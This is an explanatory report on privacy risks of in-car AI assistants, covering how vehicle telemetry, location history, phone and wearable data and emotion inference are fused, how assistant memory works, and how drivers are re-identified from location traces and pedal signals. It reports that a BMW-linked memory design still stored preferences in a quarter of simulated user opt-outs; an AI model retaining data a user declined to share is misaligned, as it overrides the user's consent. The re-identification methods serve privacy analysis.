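# Privacy risks of combining vehicle, location, wearable and emotional-state data in in-car AI assistants

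## In-car AI assistants and the data they can reach

An in-car AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions and operates car functions or online services. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. Drivers have been able to talk to their cars for years, mostly to make a call or set a destination. The newer assistants reached large numbers of ordinary cars in 2026. In April, General Motors announced that it would offer Google's Gemini in about four million Cadillac, Chevrolet, Buick and GMC vehicles already on US roads (GM, 2026). The electric-car brand Polestar began rolling out Gemini in the United States on 30 April, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Polestar starts rolling out Gemini in models with Google built-in* (2026).

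A modern car already records how people drive and where they go. An assistant gives its maker a reason to add phone contents, watch readings and a guess about the driver's mood. Much of the privacy risk comes from combining all of this data.

For example, a driver might get into her car at 7:40 for an ordinary commute, with a nine o'clock meeting across town on her calendar. Her usual route is slow this morning. Her watch logged five hours of sleep, and her heart rate is higher than normal for the time of day. Her answers to the assistant are short and flat. The assistant suggests another road with a coffee stop on the way, offers to text a colleague that she will be ten minutes late, and picks quieter music. It also mentions that she has been braking harder than usual this week and that the brake pads may need a check.

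*Our Cars Can Talk* (Agrawal, 2025), a concept article by a scientist at Amazon's hardware laboratory, proposes an assistant that would combine a car's sensor readings with the driver's routes, calendar, phone, wearables and emotional state. In one of the article's sample prompts, the assistant tells the driver, "Your vitals indicate that you might be tired", and offers to add a stop on the way to work.

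### The four data streams

The remark about braking depends on vehicle telemetry, the data a car records about its own operation and use, such as speed, braking, seat occupancy and faults. Cars often send this data to their makers. Some of it is available through OBD-II, a diagnostic interface from the mid-1990s that gives access to readings on the engine, fuel system, emissions and battery. Agrawal wants assistants to follow such readings over months because frequent hard braking or long idling helps to predict when parts will wear out, but the same record also shows how a particular person drives.

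Location history is a stored record of where a car or phone has been and when, including stops and routes. It differs from the car's current position, which any navigation system needs briefly and could then discard. The history can also come from sources other than the car. Agrawal points out that personal assistants such as Alexa and Siri already have access to home and work addresses, past routes and preferred fuel stations through the user's other devices and apps.

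The phone supplies the calendar, messages, contacts and linked apps. Wearable data are measurements from a watch, ring or band, such as heart rate, sleep and movement. They usually pass through the phone too, so it makes sense to treat phone and wearable data as one stream, although heart-rate data are much more intimate than a playlist.

Emotion inference is an automated guess about a person's emotional state from face, voice, body signals, words or driving. It overlaps with the driver monitoring system, which uses a camera or other sensor to check whether the driver is attentive or drowsy, and one camera can serve both purposes. It also overlaps with wearable data, since some radio sensors can detect breathing and heart rate in people who wear no device. A driver can also tell the assistant something about her mood directly, for example by asking for calming music.

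Using the streams together requires data fusion, which means joining data about the same person from different sources, typically through an account or an identifier for the car.

### The companies behind one conversation

Several companies may handle what a driver says and does while using an in-car assistant. The carmaker collects the telemetry and usually runs a companion phone app for locating, unlocking or managing the car. An operating-system supplier, such as Google with Android Automotive, provides the software behind the dashboard screen. Android Automotive runs in the car itself, whereas Android Auto shows a phone's apps on the car's display. An AI company provides the language model. The phone maker sets the rules under which calendar and health data can leave the phone, and app developers supply the music, messaging and watch services.

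One company can hold several of these roles. In GM's cars, Google supplies the built-in software, maps, app store and assistant. GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, a bulletin for dealership technicians, states that GM does not determine the timing of the Gemini update, and that a car may have to wait until Google adds the customer's account to the rollout.

Insurers and data brokers have an interest in the data the conversation produces. An insurer can use driving data to set prices, and a data broker collects and sells data about people with whom it usually has no direct relationship. Ford promised on 2 November 2026 not to sell either group information about how its customers drive (Gil, 2026, *Ford Promises Not to Sell Your Driving Data*). Days earlier, GM had agreed to pay $220 million to settle allegations by 36 state attorneys general that it had illegally sold drivers'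 personal information. Large technology companies also receive car data, including locations and vehicle identification numbers (VINs), the permanent codes unique to each car (Consumer Reports, *Your Car Is Sharing Data With Big Tech Companies, Study Finds*).

### From fixed commands to conversation

Older voice systems accepted a limited set of commands. The software matched the driver's words to a preset action, such as calling a contact or raising the temperature, and filled in a name or number. Requests phrased the wrong way failed, and the software used no context from earlier requests.

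A language model can infer what a driver wants from loose wording and the earlier conversation. In one of GM's examples for Gemini, a driver asks for the closest coffee shop and for a text telling her mother she will be late. She then asks for a shop with outdoor seating instead, and for her mother to be invited to meet her there. The assistant has to remember both tasks, search for places and write a new message. GM's planned second assistant is meant to interpret indirect remarks better, so that it adjusts the air conditioning when a driver says "It's getting warm in here."

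The change matters for privacy because a language model can take into account almost any fact supplied as text, such as a calendar entry or a poor night's sleep. A system that understands only commands like "call home" cannot use this information. People also talk to the new systems differently. GM suggests that drivers use Gemini to debate ideas, plan a family holiday or prepare to talk to their boss about a promotion. A driver who follows the last suggestion may reveal her pay, her ambitions and her view of her employer through conversation alone.

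### What the products use

GM plans to run two assistants side by side, which makes them useful for examining how much access an assistant needs. Gemini replaces the older Google Assistant in cars from model year 2022 onward that have Google's built-in software. Drivers must have a connection to OnStar, GM's connected-car service, sign in to Google's app store, use US English and opt in. GM instructs technicians in its TechLink publication not to accept Gemini on a customer's behalf, and owners can switch back to Google Assistant later. The four million figure is therefore the number of eligible cars, and GM has not said how many drivers accepted.

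In GM's examples, Gemini reads and summarises incoming texts, sends messages, searches near the car or along its route, and plays media from linked apps. Mood comes up only in requests for music. GM does not mention watches or emotion inference.

Accounts differ on whether Gemini also receives telemetry. Android Authority's *Google Gemini is finally taking over the dashboard* describes it as using real-time vehicle data. Walford (2026), in *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, reports that Gemini has no native access to the car's mechanical state, its sensors or a driver's behaviour over time. GM's statement that Gemini draws on the vehicle's software platform and OnStar connectivity fits either account. In one of GM's examples, a commercial driver asks for cheap fuel along a route that must end with at least half a tank, which works only if Gemini can read the fuel gauge or the driver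 reports the level. Walford's account seems more reliable on detailed telemetry, though Gemini may still receive a few simple readings. It draws on comments to CNBC by Anna Santos, the GM director responsible for voice services, and the missing access is GM's stated reason for building another assistant.

The other product is the OnStar AI Assistant, which GM presented on 21 October 2026. Dnistran reported in *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq* that it will come first to the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq, an electric SUV, through a software update "in the coming months". The assistant will have access to tyre pressure, charging status and projected range, and it will explain warning lights and plan charging stops. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said it is designed to learn the driver's preferences. She did not say which data it will learn from or how long GM will keep them,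 and that omission matters more for privacy than the assistant's access to tyre pressure. In August, Santos also declined to name the company whose language model the assistant would use.

In October 2025, GM presented AI as part of turning the car "from a mode of transportation into an intelligent assistant". It also said that its conversational AI would run on a central computing platform due in 2028, which will link propulsion, steering, braking, infotainment and safety. Sharing a platform removes some of the technical separation that now limits the assistant's access to vehicle data, though it does not by itself give the assistant every reading. A new OnStar app will replace GM's separate brand apps in 2027. Perez reports in *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car* that owners will be able to set the app's permissions for camera, microphone and location.

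Other companies are also putting AI assistants in cars. Ubergizmo's *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (2026) reports that Google began deploying Gemini more widely to Android Automotive cars in June. Google and Volkswagen announced in 2024 that they would use Gemini models to help drivers understand the state of their cars, so Gemini's limited access to vehicle data in GM's cars comes from how GM has connected it, not from a fixed property of the model. InsideEVs, which published Dnistran's report, has described Ford's new assistant as able to read a car's manual and diagnostics. Dnistran also lists in-vehicle AI assistants among the technologies Tesla and Rivian are known for.

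The evidence for emotion inference comes from trade-show demonstrations. At CES, the Las Vegas technology show, in January 2026, companies displayed systems that track heart rates and emotions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *At CES, auto and tech companies transform cars into proactive companions* (2026). Gentex, a parts supplier, seated visitors in a mock six-seat van and showed them what its cameras and sensors could detect. Brian Brackenbury, a product director at Gentex, listed drowsiness, eating, phone use and anger, and said that carmakers would decide how the vehicle responds. Gentex was showing a component that an assistant could use, and the demonstration does not establish how accurately the system detects anger.

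| System and status | Vehicle telemetry | Location | Phone and wearable data | Emotion inference | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in GM cars: shipping | Accounts conflict | Nearby places and current route; no use of stored history described | Messages and linked apps; no wearable described | None described; driver can state a mood | GM, Walford, Android Authority |
| OnStar AI Assistant: announced | Tyre pressure, charging status, range | Destinations and charging stops; no use of stored history described | None described | None described | Dnistran |
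| Gentex cabin monitoring: demonstrated | None described | None described | None described | Yes, including anger | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Agrawal's assistant: proposed on paper | Yes | Yes, including past routes | Calendar, phone and wearables | Yes | Agrawal |

GM does not document using all four data streams in Gemini, the assistant it now ships, or in the OnStar assistant it has announced. Agrawal's design combines all four, but it is only a proposal. The finding for GM may not hold for Ford, Rivian, Mercedes-Benz, BMW or Tesla, because each has its own software, suppliers and privacy terms.

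A carmaker may also collect more data than its assistant's published features suggest. In *What Are Cars Collecting?*, Moore, Yamagishi and colleagues analysed the US privacy policies of 17 large manufacturers. They found that carmakers may collect location, biometric identifiers (body measurements that can identify a person) and sound from inside the cabin, and that their disclosures are often vague or inconsistent. A company could therefore hold data that its assistant does not yet use.

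### The benefits on offer

GM presents Gemini mainly as a convenience, but also makes the safety claim that drivers can use it while keeping their "hands on the wheel and eyes on the road". It gives no figures on distraction. Speaking is probably less distracting than typing on a screen, but a debate about big ideas also takes attention, and some drivers would otherwise be driving in silence.

The claims for the OnStar assistant are more specific to the car. It should tell a driver what an error message means or whether the battery will last the trip, and a human OnStar adviser can take over when it has no clear answer. Walford adds that it should flag developing faults well before a warning light comes on. GM also plans a "kids setting", a single instruction that would lock the doors, soften the ride and sound, and adjust the seats and climate.

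GM stresses that drivers do not need to memorise commands and that Gemini can read messages aloud and translate replies. These functions could make the system more accessible to people who find menus or small text difficult, though GM's announcement makes no specific claim about disabled drivers. The initial requirement for US English also excludes some of the people who might gain most from a more flexible system.

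The safety case for in-car AI at CES was that it can detect what people in the cabin miss, such as a drowsy driver or a small child left in the car. Justin Brookman, director of marketplace policy at the advocacy group Consumer Reports, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of these technologies offer real safety benefits, but he did not think this excused companies from protecting privacy.

Many of these benefits need only one data stream for a short time. A low-tyre warning requires telemetry. A drowsiness alert requires a sensor aimed at the driver, and Brackenbury said that Gentex's system keeps its data in the car and deletes video frames after processing them. A companion that anticipates what people want needs data kept for longer. At the same show, the chipmaker Nvidia described a car that recognises a girl as she gets in, detects that it is her birthday and plays her favourite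 song. To do that, the car or a company's server has to store information about who she is.

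## How an assistant joins data about one person

A driver leaving work asks her car to "find somewhere quiet to stop on the way home". To give a useful answer, the assistant needs to know where she is, where she lives, which way she normally drives and what kind of quiet place she likes. Different companies may hold those facts, and the assistant can use them together only if it can tell that they are all about her.

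Carmakers rarely publish a full trace of such a request, so the steps below combine documented parts of several products with research designs. There may be no single car that works exactly this way.

### One request, step by step

To detect a wake phrase such as "Hey BMW", the microphone has to be on before the driver speaks. Software in the car normally checks the incoming sound for the phrase and discards whatever does not match. A steering-wheel button can also activate the assistant, and the Mercedes in InsideEVs' *I Tried Mercedes' New In-Car AI Assistant* offers both. These methods are enough for an assistant that only answers, but one that speaks first has to pick a good moment. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a driving-simulator study, points out that this requires monitoring what the driver is doing. Audi's *Data Protection Notice regarding Connect* (2026) describes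 an assistant that can already recognise patterns of use and offer, for example, to make a particular stop a regular one.

After the wake phrase, the car records the request and software converts the speech to text. At Audi, an outside provider does the conversion and sends the result back to the car. Audi processes the voice recording or text, the time, the language setting and a pseudonymised ID, a code that stands in for a person's or car's identity. If the request involves a destination, Audi also processes the search term and the car's position.

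The software then has to work out who is speaking to know which address "home" means. The simplest method is to assume that the speaker is the person whose account the car is using. An Audi sends its VIN to the company's systems in every driving cycle, roughly each time someone uses the car, and also sends the driver's login details if she uses personalised services. A voice or face profile, a stored template of someone's physical features, could identify the speaker more directly.

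Once the assistant has the driver's account, it can look up her history. Gemini's privacy notice (Google, 2026) lists the home and work addresses in a user's Google Account among the location information Google collects. Audi's route assistant processes where the car parks, which routes it takes between those places, where it charges, and the days and times. It uses the results to suggest likely destinations when the driver gets in. Another data store might hold a note from an earlier conversation, such as that she likes riverside parks.

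The car adds its current position, direction and remaining range, so the assistant can avoid suggesting a quiet car park without a charger when the battery is nearly empty.

A language model does not retain earlier conversations by itself, so other software gathers the relevant facts and puts them in the model's context window, the text it can process at one time. For this request, that text might contain her address, her usual route, the car's range, the note about parks and the last few things she said. This puts data from the car, the account and the phone in one passage, usually on a server. The model might then query a search service for parks within ten minutes of the route.

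That search can involve other companies. Audi forwards most place searches to content providers with the search term and the position or route needed, but without the VIN. Searches for Google destinations go directly from the car to the provider's systems, with the position, the search text and a pseudonymous proof that the car is authorized to use the service. The Mercedes assistant that InsideEVs tried used ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Bing and a Google Cloud navigation agent.

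When the assistant tells the driver about a riverside car park six minutes off her route, the records of that exchange outlast her stop. Audi keeps a log of the VIN, the time and the type of service for four months to trace faults. General Motors' *U.S. Consumer Privacy Statement* (2026) allows the company to collect transcripts of conversations with AI assistants, the places a driver asks to go, her contacts, her call history and her comments on the topics she discusses. The company keeps precise location for up to three years and records of events such as hard braking for up to six months. The statement gives no specific period for assistant conversations, so they fall under its general rule of keeping data for as long as necessary. It also excludes third-party services such as Google Maps, so one request to Gemini may leave records under two companies' terms.

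### What stays in the car

The wake-phrase check and the car's own controls run locally. Large language models generally need more computing power than a car has, so the harder parts of a conversation usually run in a data centre. Audi says that when a driver connects a phone through Android Auto or Apple CarPlay, the phone can receive speed, steering angle and GPS data, and the car receives call lists and playlists. It says none of this data goes to Audi's systems. The phone's apps may still send the data elsewhere.

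A car that processes data locally can still send out the results. General Motors does not collect images from cabin cameras, but it may collect a conclusion drawn from them, such as that the driver was drowsy. For an assistant deciding whether to suggest a rest stop, that conclusion is more useful than the video. How well local processing protects people therefore depends on which results the car sends out.

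### What apps can read in Android Automotive

In cars with Android Automotive, apps access the car's functions through a software layer that represents each one as a "property", such as tyre pressure or cabin temperature. Apps can read some properties, change others, or request an alert when a value changes.

Gözübüyük, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS*, examined how apps use this access. They used emulators from three carmakers, labelled A, B and C. An emulator is a software copy of the dashboard system that runs on an ordinary computer. They turned the installed apps back into readable code and searched it for properties and permissions. They then ran each app for five minutes, logged its calls to the car's functions and intercepted its network traffic. They also used a language model to compare the properties with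 the carmakers' privacy policies.

The three systems used the same underlying platform but differed widely. Maker A's system had 753 custom properties, B's had 435 and C's had 192. A's software read the car's speed about 20 times a second, and B's about five times. A's code also contained many calls for the VIN, along with GPS position and seat-belt status. In B's code, the researchers found properties that appeared to create a user profile and an identifier for other apps to use. A common identifier makes data easier to fuse because separate apps can file it under the same person.

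Third-party apps also had access. One charging app could reach 128 properties, compared with 47 for the navigation app Waze and three for Spotify. Permissions do not fully separate the data, because an app allowed to read engine speed and gear position can calculate road speed from them, even without permission to read road speed itself.

The study gives much stronger evidence about what data apps can access than about what they transmit. An app can read a value without sending it anywhere, and the researchers could not interpret most of the traffic they decrypted because it was in an encoded format. They found one readable request to Google, sent during podcast playback, that contained the car's model and a link to the podcast. Most of the traffic went to Google data centres, but other companies rent servers there, so the destination does not show who used the data. The study also used an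 emulator, without a real driver or road, and it predates Gemini's arrival in cars. It shows what data an assistant could use, which is more than any carmaker has announced.

Gözübüyük and colleagues found no mention of climate and comfort data in any of the three makers' policies. For maker A, the omission affected 110 properties, or 13% of those they checked. In their abstract, they give 13% as the share that the policies do cover, which contradicts their results. Maker C's policies covered only 8 of 33.

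### The keys that link records

To join two datasets, a company needs a linking key, which is a value that appears in both and refers to the same person, car or device.

The VIN is the most stable key because it stays with the car through new phones and changes of owner, although Audi notes that it can also point to a specific owner. An account instead follows a person from car to car, so when someone logs in to another Audi, her seat position, climate settings and other preferences can come with her.

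A phone adds its own identifiers, including a device name and Bluetooth and Wi-Fi addresses. An email address can link records across more companies because people give the same one to carmakers, shops, insurers and app developers. Two companies can match customers without exchanging readable addresses by putting their lists through the same scrambling formula, known as a hash, which turns identical addresses into identical codes. Voice and face profiles can link records when nobody has logged in, and people cannot replace them as easily as an email address.

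Companies can deliberately make keys weaker. Audi gives its traffic-information provider a different pseudonym in each driving cycle, so the provider cannot use it to connect Monday's trip with Tuesday's. Audi's route assistant, however, needs the same pseudonym every day to learn a commute. Google collects GPS location and the route taken through the Maps app built into cars, and attaches this data to an identifier that changes regularly rather than to the driver's account. But Google also says that data from using its voice assistant may be associated with the account. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* goes further and says that infotainment data, including voice commands, are not linked to a customer's identity or account. These are the companies' own descriptions. An assistant needs a lasting key to remember someone, which limits how much a company can weaken the key.

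Removing names and changing codes may not prevent datasets from being linked, because records can be matched by time and place. In the invented example below, one company holds a car's trip log and another holds readings from a watch.

| Invented record | Code | Monday | Wednesday | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car trip log | Car 7F2 | Parked at Mill Lane, 07:52 | Parked at Harbour Clinic, 16:05 | Two hard-braking events |
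| Watch log | Watch K91 | Walk began at Mill Lane, 07:54 | Walk began at Harbour Clinic, 16:07 | Five hours' sleep, raised heart rate |
| Joined profile | 7F2 and K91 | Morning at Mill Lane | Afternoon at Harbour Clinic | Braking, sleep and heart rate |

A single match at a busy car park could be a coincidence. Two matches in different places are more convincing, and a month of them would leave little doubt. If a parking receipt with an email address fits the same times, the address can identify the person in the profile. *Developing Advanced Privacy Protection Mechanisms for Connected Automotive User Experiences*, a master's thesis at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, describes working attacks of this general kind. It presents a prototype that collected data from a vehicle, a smartphone and a smartwatch, and uses real vehicle data to test ways of re-identifying people in shared datasets.

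### Three depths of fusion

Joined data can exist for a few seconds or for years. An assistant may use data together for one reply or write it to long-term memory, and a company may merge it into a customer profile. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the first two. It describes short-term memory as existing only within a session, and long-term memory as including stored text and knowledge held in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

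The assistant needs the address, the route and the note about parks together only while the model generates a reply. If every company involved then discards its copy, there is nothing left to delete. In practice, deletion means finding the transcript, the service log and whatever the search provider kept. Pseudonyms that change can make this harder, because a provider that cannot recognise the driver may also be unable to find her records when she asks it to delete them.

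Long-term memory adds new statements to the original data. The software might store "prefers quiet riverside stops", and this statement can remain after the company deletes the conversation it came from. Drivers can erase everything that Audi's route assistant has learned, or just the last 24 hours, but Audi's service provider keeps its copy until all the driver's devices have next synchronised. If a driver enters destinations while the car's privacy settings are on, they go to her online account when she turns the settings off, unless she deletes them first.

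A company-wide profile combines data from the car with other data about the customer, such as purchases, servicing, website visits and data from outside sources. General Motors says it may combine information from various sources, including third parties. Volkswagen's *Privacy Statement* for the United States lists voice commands among the data it covers, along with inferences drawn from any of that data to build a profile of a customer's preferences, characteristics, demographics and vehicle use. These statements do not prove that either company puts assistant conversations into a marketing profile. General Motors lists narrower uses for those conversations, including answering requests, internal research and product development.

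Deletion is hardest here because the company may no longer be able to tell which conclusions came from which facts. If a remark about quiet places helped put the driver in a category such as "stressed commuter", erasing the remark would not necessarily change the category. General Motors' retention limits do not apply to data it has de-identified. If a company uses conversations to train a model, the model does not store what it learned from them as a separate entry that someone could delete.

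### How in-car memory works

*CarMem* (Kirmayr, Stappen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at BMW and two German universities, is the most detailed public design for an in-car assistant's memory. The assistant is meant to remember useful preferences without storing everything a driver says. After each conversation, a language model fills in a form with 41 detailed categories, such as favourite cuisine or preferred radio station, and is supposed to ignore anything else. In the paper's example, a driver mentions a radio station and a favourite film, and the system keeps only the station because the film isn't useful in the car.

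Before saving a preference, the software compares it with existing entries in the same category. It then adds the preference, skips it as a duplicate or uses it to replace a contradictory entry. When the driver next makes a request, the software converts the request and the stored preferences into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when their meanings are similar. It gives the assistant the preferences closest to the request. A stored preference for "quiet stops" could therefore come up even if the driver asks for "somewhere peaceful".

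To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,000 short conversations for 100 invented users, each conversation containing one preference. They tested extraction on half of the conversations, using GPT-4o. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken extractions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for the four broadest categories and 0.78 for the 41 detailed ones. The system retrieved the right preference among its closest matches 87% of the time.

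The most important result for privacy is that the model still extracted a preference in 25% of cases when the researchers simulated an opt-out. They removed the relevant group of categories from the form, as if the user had refused to let the system remember that subject. Mistakes were most common between closely related subjects, such as music and radio, so a driver who opts out of one could find the same information stored under the other.

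That rate probably does not apply directly to cars on the road. The conversations were artificial and contained no speech-recognition errors, and newer models may follow the fixed list more closely. The test also left out conversations that contain no preference, which are common in real use. The list itself includes dietary preferences and disabled parking, so even a model that follows it perfectly can store sensitive information. The paper recommends showing drivers what the system has stored and letting them edit or delete it.

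It is unclear how closely commercial assistants resemble this design. BMW Group's *Milestone in in-car speech interaction thanks to AI integration* (2026) describes an assistant that uses Amazon's Alexa+ technology and draws on ongoing conversations to improve later answers. BMW began adding it to existing iX3 cars at the end of May 2026. The company does not mention CarMem or explain what the assistant retains or for how long.

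Future assistants may also remember more than words. *VoiceMem* (2026), a study of voice assistants in general, uses 316 test questions based on 53 hours of dialogue. Some test whether a system can recall background sounds, work out where a conversation took place or tell what a speaker's emotion was about. In a car, an assistant with these abilities could remember a child's voice in the back seat or an argument on the phone.

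### When the car has the wrong person

To join data about one person correctly, the assistant must identify who is speaking. Suppose the driver's husband borrows her car while it is still logged in to her account and asks for a quiet place to stop. The assistant may use her home address and past trips to answer him. It may then save his preference under her name, and every later use of her profile will include the mistake.

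On an ordinary drive, an assistant can also attribute a passenger's data to the account holder. BMW describes its assistant as a conversation partner for everyone on board, but also invites customers to link a personal Amazon account. Unless the system tells voices apart, a teenager's music requests could end up in a parent's history.

*VehicleMemBench* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models keep track of several people in one car. The researchers created 50 groups of three invented users, gave each group a history of about 80 events and asked the models to carry out 500 requests in a simulated car. A request succeeded only if every setting ended up right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded 90.6% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct memory, but only 64.8% of the time when it had to build its own memory from the conversations. Across the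 memory systems they compared, 63.9% of errors involved missing, outdated or wrongly retrieved memories.

The models had more trouble with preferences that depended on the weather, the time or the activity than with conflicting preferences among the three users, which they handled fairly well, so confusing one person with another was not the main source of these errors. But the histories were written dialogues, so the benchmark did not test whether a car can recognise who is speaking through road noise, a step that could add its own errors. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since Chen and colleagues ran their tests.

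Some carmakers have rules for shared use. Audi, for example, stops sending data to outside charging apps when the main user has logged out and someone else is driving, but this works only if people remember to switch accounts. Other functions share information by design. Every user the main user has authorised can see where the car was last parked, so a whole family can see where one person stopped.

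General Motors leaves much of the problem to the owner, asking her to tell other drivers about its privacy statement and her own choices. A voice profile could tell people apart more reliably, but the system would need a biometric template for each person it was meant to recognise.

The confusion can also continue after a car is sold. General Motors warns that contacts, address searches and preferences may stay in the car unless the owner deletes them, and that later users may be able to see them. It also asks sellers to contact the company to transfer or cancel the account, because deleting the data stored in the car does not do this.

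## What routes and driving behaviour reveal

A list of where and when a car has parked can reveal a great deal about its driver, even without data from a watch or calendar. Telemetry can also be revealing, though less obviously. Pedal and steering signals can help tell one driver from another, and even without GPS data, a record of speed can sometimes show where a car went.

### What stops show

Software has to separate parking from waiting in traffic before it can turn a location history into facts about a person. In *Transforming Speed Sequences into Road Rays on the Map with Elastic Pathing*, Gao, Firner and colleagues (2017) split their recordings wherever a driver had stayed in one place for more than five minutes, because most stops in traffic are much shorter. A carmaker could simply use the moment the driver switches the car off.

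Drivers rarely park in exactly the same spot, and GPS positions are often a few metres out, so the software groups nearby stops together. For example, it might treat stops within 75 metres of each other as one place. Setting that distance too small can split one residential street into several places, while setting it too large can merge a clinic with the supermarket next door.

Simple rules about time then label the clusters. The place where the car spends most nights is probably home, and where it spends most weekdays is probably work. In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (2007), John Krumm of Microsoft Research tested several rules for finding homes, using GPS recordings from 172 drivers. His best rule used the last stop of each day and had a median error of about 60 metres, which on many streets narrows the search to a handful of houses.

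To identify other places, the software has to look up on a map which businesses, clinics and places of worship are near a cluster, then use the timing of the visits to choose among them. The table shows how this might work for an invented driver over eight weeks.

| Where the car stopped | Pattern | Likely inference | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street | Last stop on 50 of 56 nights | Home | A partner's home |
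| Business park | Most weekdays, 08:50 to 17:20 | Workplace | A college or a long contract |
| Street beside a mosque | Seven Fridays, 12:50 to 13:50 | Attends Friday prayers | Lunch at the café opposite |
| Clinic car park | Every third Wednesday, 90 minutes | Recurring treatment | Driving a relative there |
| Block of flats | Most Saturday nights | A relationship | Caring for a parent |

A parked car's position does not show which door the driver went through, or even who was driving. Repeated visits rule out some innocent explanations but not all. A pattern of Wednesday visits fits a patient and a patient's daughter equally well, however long the record is.

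Even a single stop can be sensitive. *Elastic Pathing* (Firner, Sugrim and colleagues, 2014) cites other researchers who said a location database could show whether someone saw an AIDS counsellor, joined an anti-war rally or had been using a motel at lunchtime. A regular routine also makes any departure from it stand out. In one of Gao and colleagues' datasets, 254 trips led to only 46 destinations, 28 of which the volunteers visited more than once.

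A company can infer relationships more easily when it holds the location histories of many customers. Two cars that are often parked overnight at the same address, or that reach the same hotel ten minutes apart, suggest a connection between their drivers, even if neither has told anyone about it. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research that used people's movements to predict their social ties and family routines, such as picking up children.

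An assistant that suggests destinations, as Audi's does, needs part of this analysis. The records it uses to recognise a driver's trips to the office can also show visits to a clinic.

### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a company shares the trips of 1,000,000 cars after removing names and VINs. Someone looking for a particular driver knows roughly where she lives and works. Of all the cars, 500 spend their nights in her home area, and one in 400 spends its working days in the area where she works. If home and workplace are independent, about 500 ÷ 400, or 1.25, cars would match both.

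Two ordinary facts narrow a million cars to her own car and an average of about 1.25 others. The chance that no other car fits is (399/400)^499, or about 29%. If she also goes every week to a gym that one in 50 of the cars visits, and this too is independent, the average number of other matches falls to 0.025, and the chance that hers is the only match rises to about 97.5%.

People tend to work near where they live, so home and workplace are not independent. If cars from her home zone are ten times as likely as average to go to her workplace zone, about 12.5 cars match both zones, and the searcher needs another fact to identify hers. A driver with an unusual commute is easier to find than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

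In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), Golle and Partridge measured how many US workers share the same pair of home and work locations. When both locations were identified by census block, often a single city block, the median number of workers with the same pair was one. The median was 21 for census tracts, which are closer in size to neighbourhoods, and 34,980 for counties.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), the best-known study of unique location traces, analysed fifteen months of mobile-phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. The records gave the time to the nearest hour and the place only to the nearest phone mast. Four randomly chosen points from a person's record were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half. By the study's formula, making the data ten times coarser would reduce the share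 of unique traces by only about a fifth.

People can still be easy to single out in a much larger population. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye used a model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The minimum they could prove was much lower, at 22% for four points, though it rose to 87% for five.

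To name the driver behind a unique trace, someone still has to know a few of the driver's real movements or have a list of addresses to compare with the trace. When Krumm looked up the home locations he had estimated in a free web directory, he got the right name for only about 5% of the drivers. A carmaker or data broker with its own address list would probably do better. Car records give much more exact positions than phone-mast records, which makes each trace more distinctive, although a shared car's trace mixes the movements of several people. Adding noise to the positions can make matching harder, but it also makes the data less useful.

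### Recognising a driver from pedals and steering

When two or three people in a household share one car, it may be more important to know which of them was driving. Driver fingerprinting tries to identify the driver from how the car moves and how the controls are used.

Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues (2016), in *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, asked 15 people to drive the same 2009 sedan. Each performed manoeuvres in a closed car park, then drove a loop of about 50 miles around Seattle at the same time of day with the same radio station playing. The researchers logged 16 signals that the car already broadcast on its internal network, including brake and accelerator position, steering angle and speed.

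The researchers divided the recordings into three-second windows and calculated 48 features for each signal, such as its minimum, maximum and variation. Using 90% of the data, they trained one classifier for each pair of drivers to tell them apart. They then identified the driver in the remaining 10% by counting the classifiers' votes. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| Signals used | Car park, about 8 minutes | First road section, about 18 minutes | Second road section, about 135 minutes |
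|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator pedal | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| Steering angle | 31% | 65% | 83% |
| Brake pedal | 50% | 87% | 100% |
| All signals | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Enev and colleagues found that the brake pedal revealed far more about who was driving than the accelerator did. Using all the signals, they needed less than 20 minutes of road driving from each person to identify drivers. To check whether the fingerprint lasted, they had one driver make five more round trips on other days and roads, and the system recognised that driver 91% of the time. This suggests that a driving fingerprint can last, but the test covered only one person. They did not test whether a fingerprint carries over to another car, and they only speculated that their approach would work in much larger groups.

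### What later tests found

Many of the studies that followed were just as small. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou, 2025) reviewed six public datasets for driver fingerprinting. None had more than 19 drivers, five used only one car each, and four used a fixed route for all drivers. Reported accuracy was often close to perfect. For example, the first study to use a dataset of ten drivers' trips in a Kia Soul in Seoul reached 99.8% on city streets.

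Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPEST*, returned to the Kia recordings and found that accuracy depended heavily on how they split the data. When they shuffled all the data before dividing it into training and test sets, every model scored above 99%. But shuffling puts neighbouring moments from one drive in both sets, so a model can recognise the trip without learning anything lasting about the driver. When they held back a whole drive for testing, accuracy fell to between 17% and 66%, depending on the model and the drive, compared with 10% for guessing among ten drivers.

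The same researchers reached 91.7% with 45 truck drivers, but each driver made only one trip, all in the same vehicle and on the same route. The model was trained on the first 80% of each trip and tested on the rest. The study therefore shows that a system can keep recognising someone during a drive, but provides little evidence that it could recognise them on a later trip. Enev and colleagues' main experiment has a similar weakness, because each person's training and test data came from one session.

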